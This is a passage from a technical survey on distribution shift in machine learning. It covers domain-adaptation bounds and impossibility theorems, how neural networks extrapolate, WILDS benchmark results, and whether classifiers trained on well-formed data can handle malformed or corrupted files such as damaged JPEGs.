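The square-root term can make the bound vacuous even without a shift. The term grows with *d*, the VC dimension of *H*, which is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in *H* can label in every possible way. For *d* = 1,000, *m*′ = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 1.98, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions. The bound is more useful for identifying what adaptation depends on than for predicting an error rate.

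A large λ means no classifier in *H* does well on both kinds of file. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that we then cannot expect to find a good target classifier by training on the source alone.

### The matching impossibility results

A vacuous bound doesn't prove that a model will fail, since a better algorithm might have a stronger guarantee. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined that possibility in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. The algorithms they study receive labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. The paper considers a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, the common assumption that the mix of inputs changes but the label of any given input does not.

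The bound implies that a small divergence and a small λ together are sufficient. The paper proves that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If only one of the two is small, there are source and target distributions for which every algorithm fails on some labelling rule, meaning that its error rate is at least one half with probability at least one half, at any sample size. The theorem for a small λ requires a region of inputs on which the classifiers in *H* mark more than two different sets as positive, each nested inside the next. Simple thresholds meet this condition. The theorem for a small divergence requires a VC dimension much smaller than the number of possible inputs. This condition is easy to meet for files, since there are 256<sup>1024</sup> possible one-kilobyte files.

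The construction behind the proofs uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source is the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target is the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. *H* is the set of thresholds, which assign 1 to everything left of some position and 0 to everything right of it. Any interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point belongs to both distributions, so none can change its label. Yet the best threshold for the source is wrong on nearly all of the target. Covariate shift is just as uninformative when a parser selects the training files. If no rejected files occur in training, assuming that a file's label stays the same does not help predict the labels of rejected files.

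The paper also gives a pair of tasks that look almost the same to the algorithm. Re-weighting the training data reduces the target error from 1 to nearly 0 in one task and raises it from 0 to nearly 1 in the other. According to the paper, disjoint supports only make the examples clearer. Giving the missing points a very small probability would not change the outcome, so a few stray malformed files in a training set may not be enough.

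*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total sample size required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of that sample can be unlabelled target data. This is a good reason to keep the files that a parser rejects, even if they are never labelled.

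These are all worst-case results, which assume a labelling rule on which the algorithm fails. Accidental disk damage seldom produces such a rule, but a malware author who studies the detector might.

### Assumptions that restore hope

According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), methods for adapting to a new distribution typically require data from that distribution, a test support inside the training support, or a known causal structure. When the training data include only files that a parser accepted, the files it rejected lie outside the training support, so the second condition fails. Without labelled malformed files, a developer has to assume some structure.

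Such assumptions can support strong conclusions about unseen inputs. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) connects this problem to truncated statistics, where the goal is to recover a whole distribution from samples of one region. If the distribution is known to be a bell curve, for example, the visible part determines the rest. For sufficiently regular functions, *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives guarantees that depend only on where the test inputs lie, not on how they are distributed there. Regularity is hard to defend for raw bytes, because one changed digit can alter the correct answer. The assumptions below suit files better. We can test them on a 100-kilobyte file in which random bytes have overwritten the first kilobyte, the header, and the rest is intact.

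One assumption is that the answer depends on local patterns, which remain familiar even when the input as a whole is not. Suppose a model divides a file into 100 blocks of one kilobyte, gives each a score from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. If one block is damaged, the other 99 keep their scores, so the average moves by at most 0.01. If the model instead takes the highest score, the damaged block alone can determine the answer. A clean test set might not reveal this difference between the architectures. If the damaged block contains the header, it may also have specified how to read the body, for instance by naming the compression method. A model that relied on that information may then misread the whole body, even though every byte of it is intact.

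*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) defines a new task as reachable in one step if it combines a task from training with a transformation that also occurred in training. By analogy, the intact version of the damaged file is the starting point, and overwriting its header is the transformation. Clean-only training contains no example of that transformation, but corruption training would supply it.

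Another assumption is invariance, meaning that the damage does not change the model's output. A model that ignores the first kilobyte gives the same output whether or not that kilobyte is damaged, so such damage adds nothing to the divergence. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that invariance built into a network is exact at any distance from the data, but only for the changes it covers. This model would have no protection against damage at byte 5,000. It also loses any useful information in the header, which raises its error on clean files. If malformed headers are themselves a sign of malice, as the PolySwarm data suggest, the model discards that evidence.

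Damaged and intact files may overlap in a learned representation even when their bytes differ. A network converts each file into a list of numbers before classifying it, and it may give a damaged file numbers close to those of intact files with the same content. Importance weights calculated from these numbers could then be well defined. For the file with the broken header, this works if the representation comes mainly from the body. But overlap does not guarantee correct classification, because a network could also place malicious damaged files among harmless intact ones. The divergence would then be small and λ large, and a developer could not detect the problem from unlabelled files.

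Overlap also doesn't arise automatically. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 formed clear clusters for those digits, while 5 to 9 remained mixed together. The damaged file is an easier case because its class occurred in training, but the same thing could happen if the damage affects features that never varied in the training data.

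### What networks do far from their data

The impossibility results allow a model to give any answer on unseen inputs, but real networks are more predictable because their architecture and training favour some functions over others. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that, in the limit of infinite width, the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range. Such networks therefore fail to extrapolate most curved functions.

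A model can learn a linear function correctly everywhere, provided the training data cover all directions. In the experiments, errors grew much larger when one input dimension was constant in training. A strict parser creates the same condition when it accepts only files that begin with `%PDF-`. Those five bytes are then constant in the training set, so clean data provide no evidence of how the output should change if they differ.

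Later work by Rocha and colleagues tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many current networks use. They trained a GELU network on *x*² between −3 and 3. At 200 and −200, it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, but the correct value for both is 40,000. Although a single GELU unit grows in only one direction, 14 of their 15 trained networks grew in both.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence bounded for any input. Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. They also trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins, using proteins below a certain surface area, and tested them on larger ones. The networks explained 50% of the variation among the larger proteins with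 layer normalisation and 31% without it. On proteins of familiar size, the figures were about 60% and 58%. They acknowledge that a bounded answer can still be wrong, for example when the true trend continues in a straight line.

These results matter more for models that use extracted features than for byte-level models, because a feature such as the number of objects in a file can be a thousand times larger than any value in training, while a byte is always between 0 and 255. Damaged files usually contain familiar values in unfamiliar arrangements, and experiments on images and text are more relevant to that case.

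Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a standard classifier, that solution is the share of each class in the training set. They observed the drift on eight datasets, with several architectures and loss functions.

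Their explanation is that the later layers of a network respond strongly only to patterns similar to those in training. An unfamiliar input produces weaker signals, which shrink further at each layer until the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that the network adds along the way. Together, these biases give roughly the optimal constant solution. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks learn this solution early in training, before they use the input, and that biases play a large part in this.

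Predictions did not always drift toward the constant. They moved away from it when Kang and colleagues deliberately altered inputs to fool a digit classifier. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, had the same effect on a model that estimates age from photographs. The model gave older estimates for noisier images, perhaps because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. This exception matters because, of all their tests, impulse noise looks most like overwriting bytes at random. The evidence on text is also weaker than it seems. For their one text dataset, they kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model is likely to be less confident about those anyway. Every image in the study had already passed through a decoder, so none of the experiments tested malformed files.

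A network's outputs can grow on unseen inputs or drift towards a constant, and these two findings are compatible. Rocha and colleagues expect growth in networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and drift in networks with many inputs or bounded outputs. They consider drift more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible value than an absurd one.

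### When a constant prediction is safe

Kang and colleagues also trained models to choose between ten image classes and abstention. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. Naming a class without using the image earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. A model trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier never abstained, because the best constant solution for its loss does not include abstaining.

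For a malware detector, safety depends on the training mix and on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose 10% of the training files are malicious, so that the network's output for a badly damaged file drifts towards a probability of 0.10. If the detector blocks files above 0.5, it will let the damaged file through. If missing a malicious file is 20 times as harmful as blocking a harmless one, the best threshold for the same network is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the detector will block the file. If it is only 5 times as harmful, the best threshold is 1/6 and the detector will let the file through. The 0.10 estimate may also be far too low for malformed files, which are more often malicious than others.

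A constant prediction is rarely safe when another program uses the predicted quantity directly. If a model that reads invoice totals drifts towards the average total, it gives no warning, and the wrong total looks ordinary. A model that also predicts its own margin of error does better in principle, because its best constant solution includes a wide margin that can serve as a warning. In practice, such warnings may not appear reliably.

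### Error from the shift and error from lost information

Some errors on damaged files would remain even with perfect training. Let η(*x*) be the probability that a file with exactly the bytes *x* is malicious. The best possible classifier picks the likelier label and errs with probability min(η(*x*), 1 − η(*x*)). The average of this probability over the damaged files is the irreducible error. Ben-David and colleagues' framework allows for this error because its labels can be fractions. The irreducible error also sets a minimum for λ. Errors beyond the irreducible error come mainly from the shift, and training on the right data could remove them.

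Suppose a parser rejects 1,000 files, half of them malicious. In 700 of them only the header is broken, and the body determines the label. In the other 300 the body is gone, and the best remaining clue, the file's length, gives the right label 60% of the time. A clean-only model might produce these results:

| | Body intact | Body destroyed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Model's errors | 180 | 150 | 330 |
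| Irreducible errors | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Remaining errors | 180 | 30 | 210 |

The model is right on 67% of the files, and training on corrupted files could not raise that above 88%. On the files with destroyed bodies it does no better than chance, but only 30 of its 150 errors there are avoidable. Most of the 210 avoidable errors are on files whose content survived. If the model also errs on 1% of undamaged files, about ten of those 210 probably have nothing to do with the shift.

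Damage to files can lower the irreducible error only if it adds information about their labels, for example because it is more common in malicious files. A detector might therefore do better on malformed files than on intact ones, provided it had labelled examples to learn the connection from.

Nobody knows η(*x*) for real data, but a researcher can set an upper limit on the irreducible error by training a second model on labelled damaged files and testing it on other damaged files. If that model were right on 85% of the files in the example, the irreducible error would be at most about 15%, so at least about 18 of the clean-only model's 33 percentage points of error would be avoidable.

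## The WILDS benchmarks and other tests on natural shifts

In natural shifts, every input still parses but comes from a new hospital, camera or country. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) built *WILDS* from ten datasets with such shifts, and for several of them also trained a second model of this kind, on data that included the target distribution. Models lost a lot of accuracy on the shifted inputs even though these were well-formed, but it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the shift.

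### How WILDS works

Every example in WILDS has an input, a correct answer and a domain, which is where the example came from, such as the hospital that prepared a tissue slide. Each domain *d* has its own distribution *P*<sub>d</sub>, and the training distribution is a weighted mixture of them,

*P*<sub>train</sub> = Σ *q*<sub>d</sub> *P*<sub>d</sub>,

where *q*<sub>d</sub> is the share of training examples from domain *d*. The test distribution mixes the domains with different weights.

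In domain generalisation, the test domains do not appear in the training set. Camelyon17, for example, has training slides from three hospitals and test slides from another. In subpopulation shift, the training set includes every test domain, but some are rare, and the score is usually for the domain where the model does worst. Some datasets combine the two. FMoW has satellite images from before 2013 for training and from 2016 onwards for testing, and its score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.

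When a model trains only on clean files, malformed files are a domain with zero weight in training, so handling them is a case of domain generalisation. The WILDS training sets, however, cover many domains, including 243 cameras in iWildCam and 5,477 code repositories in Py150, so an algorithm can detect which properties vary between domains and learn to ignore them. Koh and colleagues chose the datasets for this reason, because they wanted shifts that a better method could plausibly overcome. Files that all passed the same parser have no comparable variation in well-formedness.

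A shift also had to cause a large drop in performance to be included in WILDS. The WILDS paper tested several other shifts, such as new product categories in Amazon reviews, and left out those that did little harm. The gaps in the table therefore indicate how bad natural shifts can be, not how bad they usually are. The scores are from 2021, for models with standard training.

| Dataset and task | What changes | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
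|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: name the animal in a photo | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17: detect tumour tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1: identify a genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: predict a molecule's lab results | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat: locate heads of wheat | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
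| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | Group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW: classify land use | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap: estimate wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation (urban or rural, whichever is lower) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon: predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
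| Py150: complete Python code | Repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Accuracy on iWildCam fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests that rare species account for much of the drop in macro F1. For CivilComments and Amazon, the in-distribution figure is the average over the whole test set.

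### What to compare the shifted score with

Suppose a detector finds 80% of the wheat heads in European photographs and 60% in North American ones. The shift may have caused the drop, because the American wheat may look different from the wheat in the detector's training data. But the cause may be denser growth rather than the shift, since denser wheat has more overlapping heads and any detector would miss more of them.

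To tell whether a model loses accuracy because of the shift or because the target data are harder, Koh and colleagues keep the test set fixed and change the training set. Ideally, they would train a second model only on the target domain, but there is rarely enough labelled data for that, so they train it on a mixture of source and target. If the second model does much better on the same test inputs, those inputs were not too hard for this type of model, and the first model lost accuracy because of the shift. If it does no better, the target data are probably harder.

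For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one slide from the test hospital into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the shift lowered accuracy by at least 11.9 points. They consider this an underestimate because one slide is so little data. The table's gap of 22.9 points is between scores on different hospitals, and it also depends on how the developer decides when to stop training. They stopped when accuracy peaked on a separate validation hospital. When they used held-out patches from the training hospitals for this decision, the in-distribution score rose to 98.7% and the test score fell to 65.8%, a gap of 32.9 points, though the architecture and hospitals were the same in all three comparisons.

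The method can also show that a shift is not the cause of a performance gap. Koh and colleagues applied it to a model that uses records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Of the Black pedestrians the model flagged, 13.5% had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better for them, at 13.1%. A shortage of examples was also an unlikely cause, since more than 90% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and they left the dataset out of WILDS.

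Part of the Amazon gap is due to chance, because each reviewer in the test set has only 75 reviews. Koh and colleagues calculate that if the model were equally good on everyone, its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still be 65.4%, 6.5 points below the average. For reviewers who were in the training set, the actual 10th-percentile accuracy was 57.3%, only 3.5 points higher than for new reviewers. Most of the 18.1-point gap therefore has little to do with the reviewers being new.

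A study of malformed files would face the same problem, because a lower score on them partly reflects irreducible error from lost content. The score may also reflect a different mix of easy and hard files, since malformed files tend to come from unusual software or attackers.

### Algorithms that use domain labels

Koh and colleagues tested three alternatives to standard training, all of which use the domain labels. Two of them act on the features that a network computes from each input before its final layer classifies it. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of these features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. The third method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss on the worst domain instead of the average loss.

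| Dataset | Standard training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The three methods clearly improved results only on CivilComments, where the best result is still 22 points below the average accuracy of 92.2%. On most of the other datasets, standard training did at least as well as all three. On Camelyon17, CORAL and IRM did best on the validation hospital with the weakest penalties tried, which made them most similar to standard training.

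CivilComments is the exception because its worst group is a minority of the training set, and Group DRO gives that group more weight. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains from CORAL and IRM to the same effect, because their versions of these algorithms sample minority domains more often. Like importance weighting, this works only if the training set contains examples from the group, so a developer would need labelled malformed files to try Group DRO on them.

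### Unlabelled data

Most systems accumulate unlabelled inputs at no extra cost, whereas labelling them is expensive. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. Some come from the test domains and others from additional domains, such as 3,215 more camera traps. According to the WILDS website, the labelled data and evaluation metrics did not change, so earlier results remain comparable.

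Sagawa and colleagues tested methods that align the features of labelled and unlabelled inputs, train a model on its own predictions, or pretrain a network on unlabelled data. Many did no better than standard training without the unlabelled data. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. The successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of an input, such as a cropped or recoloured photograph, that should have the same label. Comparable alterations are harder to find for text and molecules. On the text datasets, continuing to pretrain a language model on the new text did not help.

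Files that a parser rejects are also unlabelled data from the target distribution, and the impossibility results gave a reason to keep them. The WILDS results make it less likely that keeping them is enough. Augmentation works for tissue slides because pathologists know that a different stain doesn't change the diagnosis. To augment raw bytes, a developer would need to know which changes preserve a file's meaning, and this depends on the format and the byte's position.

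### Pretrained models

Pretraining on far larger collections has improved these scores more than any of the algorithms above. OpenAI trained the model CLIP to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify images without further training (zero-shot) by comparing each image with a short description of every class. Developers can also fine-tune it by continuing its training on labelled examples of the task.

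Zero-shot CLIP does badly on WILDS. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports 50.1% on Camelyon17, where guessing gives 50%. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning a medium-sized CLIP model. The table gives some of its results, along with the 2021 scores in the top row and the 2025 paper's scores for a larger CLIP model at the bottom.

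| Model | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 2021 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.3 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| CLIP, SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 42.8 |
| Larger CLIP, FLYP | – | 41.9 | 46.0 |

SAE-FT, Morelli and colleagues' own method, penalises fine-tuning for activating features that were inactive in the original model. FLYP continues CLIP's original training, with the class labels written out as captions. *AutoFT* (2024), which learns the training objective, did better with a version of the larger model that takes higher-resolution images, beating the previous best results by 6.0 points on iWildCam and 1.5 on FMoW.

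On new cameras, ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP gained 4.6 points over the 2021 model, while the score on familiar cameras hardly changed, so the gap shrank from 16.0 points to 11.6. *Dual Risk Minimization* (2024) reports nearly the same result for ordinary fine-tuning, 35.0 on new cameras. It also reports that training only CLIP's final layer gave 31.1 on iWildCam and 30.5 on FMoW, about the same as the 2021 models. The gain apparently required adapting the whole network to the task, not just using pretrained features.

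The differences between fine-tuning methods are less impressive. SAE-FT scored 38.1, with a variation of 1.6 between runs, and another method in the comparison scored 37.1. A plain penalty on any change in CLIP's output features matched SAE-FT on FMoW. Some of the progress since 2021 may also come from better tuning. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that minor changes to the training settings raised the standard FMoW baseline by a relatively large margin.

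### New hospitals and new cameras in 2026

Networks trained with standard methods still lose accuracy on Camelyon17 when they are tested on new hospitals. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained the same type of network that Koh and colleagues had used. It classified 96.6% of patches correctly in distribution, 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other. They wanted to estimate how common tumours were in the new patches. The network's average prediction was 33.9%, while the true share was 50%. The estimate looks plausible, but a hospital that relied on it would have underestimated how common tumours were by about a third.

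Models pretrained on pathology slides perform far better. *PRISM* (2026) tested eight pretrained models on Camelyon17, training on labels from one hospital and testing at another, for all twenty ordered pairs. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen tumour patch higher than a randomly chosen normal one. CLIP averaged 0.849, while the seven pathology models ranged from 0.966 to 0.995. Their pretraining probably covered most of the staining differences that had made the test hospital's slides unfamiliar.

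These scores are not comparable with the accuracies above because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patches. A model could rank them almost perfectly and still classify most tumours as normal if the new hospital's stain lowered all its scores. The network in the 2026 rerun predicted too few tumours, which is consistent with this kind of error, although its ranking may also have worsened. The problem also remains unsolved in pathology more broadly. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found that three widely used pathology models still lost accuracy at unfamiliar institutions when classifying whole slides, for example by cancer subtype or gene mutation.

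*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026), a more recent camera-trap study outside WILDS, compared four available systems on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The best, DeepFaune-SSA, named the species correctly in 90.1% of images, though none of its training data came from these sites. It uses a general detector to find the animal, then classifies the cropped image with a pretrained network that Fergus's group fine-tuned on about 52,000 African images. Two single-step systems with the same regional training data reached only 55.6% and 54.7%, and failed to find any animal in about a quarter of the images. Splitting the task may have helped because the general detector was trained to find animals on millions of images, while the single-step systems had to learn this from the regional data alone.

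The fourth system, SpeciesNet, scored 53.0% for a different reason. When its confidence is low, it gives a broader label such as the genus or family, and it named a species in only 57% of images. About 93% of the species names it gave must therefore have been correct. This coverage would be too low for a ranger who needs an alert for every rhinoceros, but an ecologist who can check the remaining images by hand might prefer a broader label to a wrong species name.

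### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data?

Developers usually choose the model with the best score on ordinary test data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) gave some support for this habit in *Accuracy on the Line*. They compared many models and found that accuracy on shifted data rose with accuracy on ordinary data in a nearly straight line, once they rescaled both axes. The pattern held for several variants of standard photo collections and for FMoW and iWildCam. Models on the line still lose accuracy under the shift, but their ranking stays the same.

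They also found weaker relationships, notably on Camelyon17 and for some artificial corruptions of small photographs. Koh and colleagues' results illustrate the Camelyon17 exception. They trained the same network ten times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. When they used data from the training hospitals to decide when to stop training, accuracy on patches from those hospitals averaged 98.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the test hospital, accuracy averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 4.9, and the scores from the training hospitals would not have helped anyone choose the best run.

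Results from one new domain may not predict results in another. In the main Camelyon17 experiment, accuracy averaged 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose because its patches looked the most distinctive. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam.

Fine-tuning can also break the relationship. In Morelli and colleagues' comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 68.3% to 81.3%, but its average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and deliberately hard photographs, fell from 59.5% to 59.1%. WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, scored 81.7% on ImageNet and 64.4% on the shifted versions. Testing only on ImageNet would have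 shown almost no difference between the two fine-tuned models.

Artificial corruption is one of the cases where the line relating accuracy on original data to accuracy on shifted data fits poorly, and it resembles file damage more than a new satellite image does. A malware detector with 99.5% accuracy on intact files may well do worse on damaged ones than a detector with 99.0%.

Web-scale training also makes it hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a model. Older robustness tests add blur, noise or compression artefacts to photographs, but the web is already full of blurred and badly compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore built LAION-C, which uses six artificial distortions designed to be rare even in web-scale training data. LAION-C was hard for current models, but the best of them matched or beat the best human observers. This is good evidence that learned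 models need not fail on strange inputs. However, the distorted images are still valid image files that a decoder can open without difficulty.

### Parsed inputs only

WILDS has the same limit because a program decodes or structures its inputs before they reach the model. Camelyon17 consists of small square patches cut from slides, PovertyMap of numerical arrays, and OGB-MolPCBA of molecular graphs. Koh and colleagues also cleaned the data, as most developers would. For example, they removed Amazon reviews that contained HTML or had no text, although a working review system would receive both.

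The filter is most explicit in Py150. Its files come from a corpus by ETH SRI, a research group in Zurich, which collected Python programs from GitHub and kept only those that the Python 2.7 parser accepted. The sample program in the corpus's documentation contains the line `print x+1`, which is a syntax error in Python 3, while files that used syntax new in Python 3 would have been excluded. Koh and colleagues then split this corpus by repository. Every file on both sides of the split had passed the same parser, so *r*, the share of rejected inputs, is zero by construction. The fall from 75.4% to 67.9% is therefore a fall in *a*, the accuracy on accepted inputs, and provides no information about *b*, the accuracy on the rest.

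The Py150 model completes code from the text before the cursor, and an unfinished line such as `norm = np.` does not parse by itself. The model therefore handles fragments that a strict parser would reject, and does so fairly well, but it was trained on exactly such fragments, all cut from valid programs. This is evidence that a learned model can handle unparsable text when its training includes that kind of text. It does not show that a model can handle kinds of unparsable text that were absent from its training.

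Fergus's camera-trap study includes an unplanned example of an input that these test sets leave out, the incomplete image file. The cameras send images over weak mobile connections, and an upload can take 40 seconds. In one case, an early version of the software opened an image one second after its upload began, found no animal and raised no alert. The software now waits until the file has stopped growing and, for JPEG images, until the marker that ends the file has arrived. If the marker does not arrive within five minutes, the software processes the incomplete file anyway. The 90.1% accuracy comes from a collection of stored images, so it does not show how well the classifier handles incomplete ones.

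A 23-point drop at a new hospital doesn't imply a larger drop on a broken file. The PDF whose object began one byte late was almost identical to a valid file, and the difference might not affect a byte-level model's output at all. But a single wrong byte in compressed data can scramble everything after it. Neither kind of damage fits naturally on a scale from familiar to unfamiliar hospitals. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to one type of shift often fails to carry over to another.

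The optimistic argument has a similar weakness. Pathology models do well at new hospitals probably because their pretraining included many stains. Developers generally build these pretraining sets from files that decode, so a larger set will contain images from more hospitals, cameras and countries, but not necessarily more malformed files. Raw web text may be different because it contains plenty of broken code and markup.

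The evidence applies more directly to systems that repair a file and then pass it to an ordinary model. If the repair restores the original image exactly, the model receives a familiar input and should do as well as usual. If the repair leaves the lower half of the image grey, the model receives a well-formed but unusual image, and the WILDS results are a reason not to trust its answer without testing. That test should use several kinds of damage and several training runs, because the Camelyon17 results varied so much between hospitals and between runs.

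The mixed-training experiment would also work for malformed files. Koh and colleagues moved one slide from the Camelyon17 test set into the training set. Its roughly 5,100 patches were about 6% of the test patches and less than 2% of the enlarged training set, but adding them raised accuracy by 11.9 points. A developer with a thousand labelled malformed files could add a hundred of them to the training set and test both the old and new models on the other nine hundred. A large improvement would show that much of the clean-only model's error was avoidable. If accuracy stayed the same, the cause could be either destroyed content or too few examples, and the developer would need to add more files to find out which.

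## Damaged image files: classifying bytes that no longer decode

Experiments on damaged JPEG photographs come closest to measuring *b*, the accuracy on inputs that a parser rejects. In one experiment, standard decoders could open fewer than 1% of the files after random damage to about an eighth of each file's bytes. A byte-level classifier trained only on intact files still identified the action in the picture 53% of the time, compared with 61% on intact files and 2.5% for guessing. This is good evidence that training on well-formed data can carry over to malformed files, although the damage was artificial and heavier damage ruined the classifier's accuracy too.

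### Why one wrong byte can ruin a JPEG

A JPEG encoder separates an image's brightness from its colour and cuts each into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It converts each block into 64 rounded coefficients, which give the strengths of different patterns of light and dark. The first coefficient gives the block's average level, and the encoder stores only its difference from the previous block's. Finally, it writes the results in a Huffman code, which uses shorter strings of bits for more common values.

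Nothing separates one string from the next, so a decoder can find the start of a string only by decoding the one before it. In a small code where A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111, the message BACAA is 10011000. If the first bit flips, the decoder reads 00011000 as AAACAA. The last three letters are correct because the decoder is again starting each string at the right bit, but the message now has six letters instead of five.

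*Bitstream-Corrupted JPEG Images are Restorable* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three wrong bits made the decoder lose one block. The decoder then resynchronised, but every later block was placed one position too far left. The later blocks also had the wrong brightness or colour, because each block's average level is calculated from that of the block before. JPEG decoding tends to resynchronise because a special code marks the end of most blocks. According to the paper, however, standard decoders stop when they meet a string that is not in the code or a block with more than 64 coefficients, so they never reach later data that would have decoded correctly. The header is also vulnerable, since it contains the code tables.

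As a partial remedy, the JPEG standard lets an encoder insert restart markers, which are two-byte codes placed at regular intervals. At each marker the decoder starts a fresh string and resets the running average level, so damage need not spread past the next marker. The markers are numbered, which helps a decoder put later blocks in the right place. Many programs leave out these optional markers.

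The damage from a single wrong byte usually goes undetected. *Compressed-Language Models for Understanding Compressed File Formats* (Pérez, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested every possible one-byte change to the files of ten handwritten digits and ten colour photographs, all 32 pixels square. OpenCV, a widely used image library, treated only 15% of the altered digit files and 18% of the altered photographs as invalid, and opened the rest as ordinary images.

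Adding noise to pixels after decoding is a much milder test than corrupting the file's bytes. Changing 12% of an image's pixels leaves the other 88% with the same values and positions, and any image classifier can still take the image as input. Changing 12% of a JPEG's bytes may leave almost no correct pixels, or make the file impossible to decode.

### How a byte-level classifier reads an image

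Most of the recent experiments build on ByteFormer, which Horton, Mehta and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Bytes Are All You Need*. The model converts each byte into one of 256 learned embeddings, each a list of 192 numbers. A JPEG of 224 by 224 pixels at the highest quality setting has about 48,600 bytes, too many for a transformer to compare every pair. A convolution therefore summarises the bytes eight at a time, in steps of four, which leaves about 12,100 vectors. The model then adds a code to each vector for its place in the sequence.

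The sequence then passes through twelve transformer layers, in which each position attends only to others in a window of 128. The model halves the sequence length six times along the way, so later layers cover wider stretches of the file. Finally, it averages the remaining positions and uses the average to compute a score for each class.

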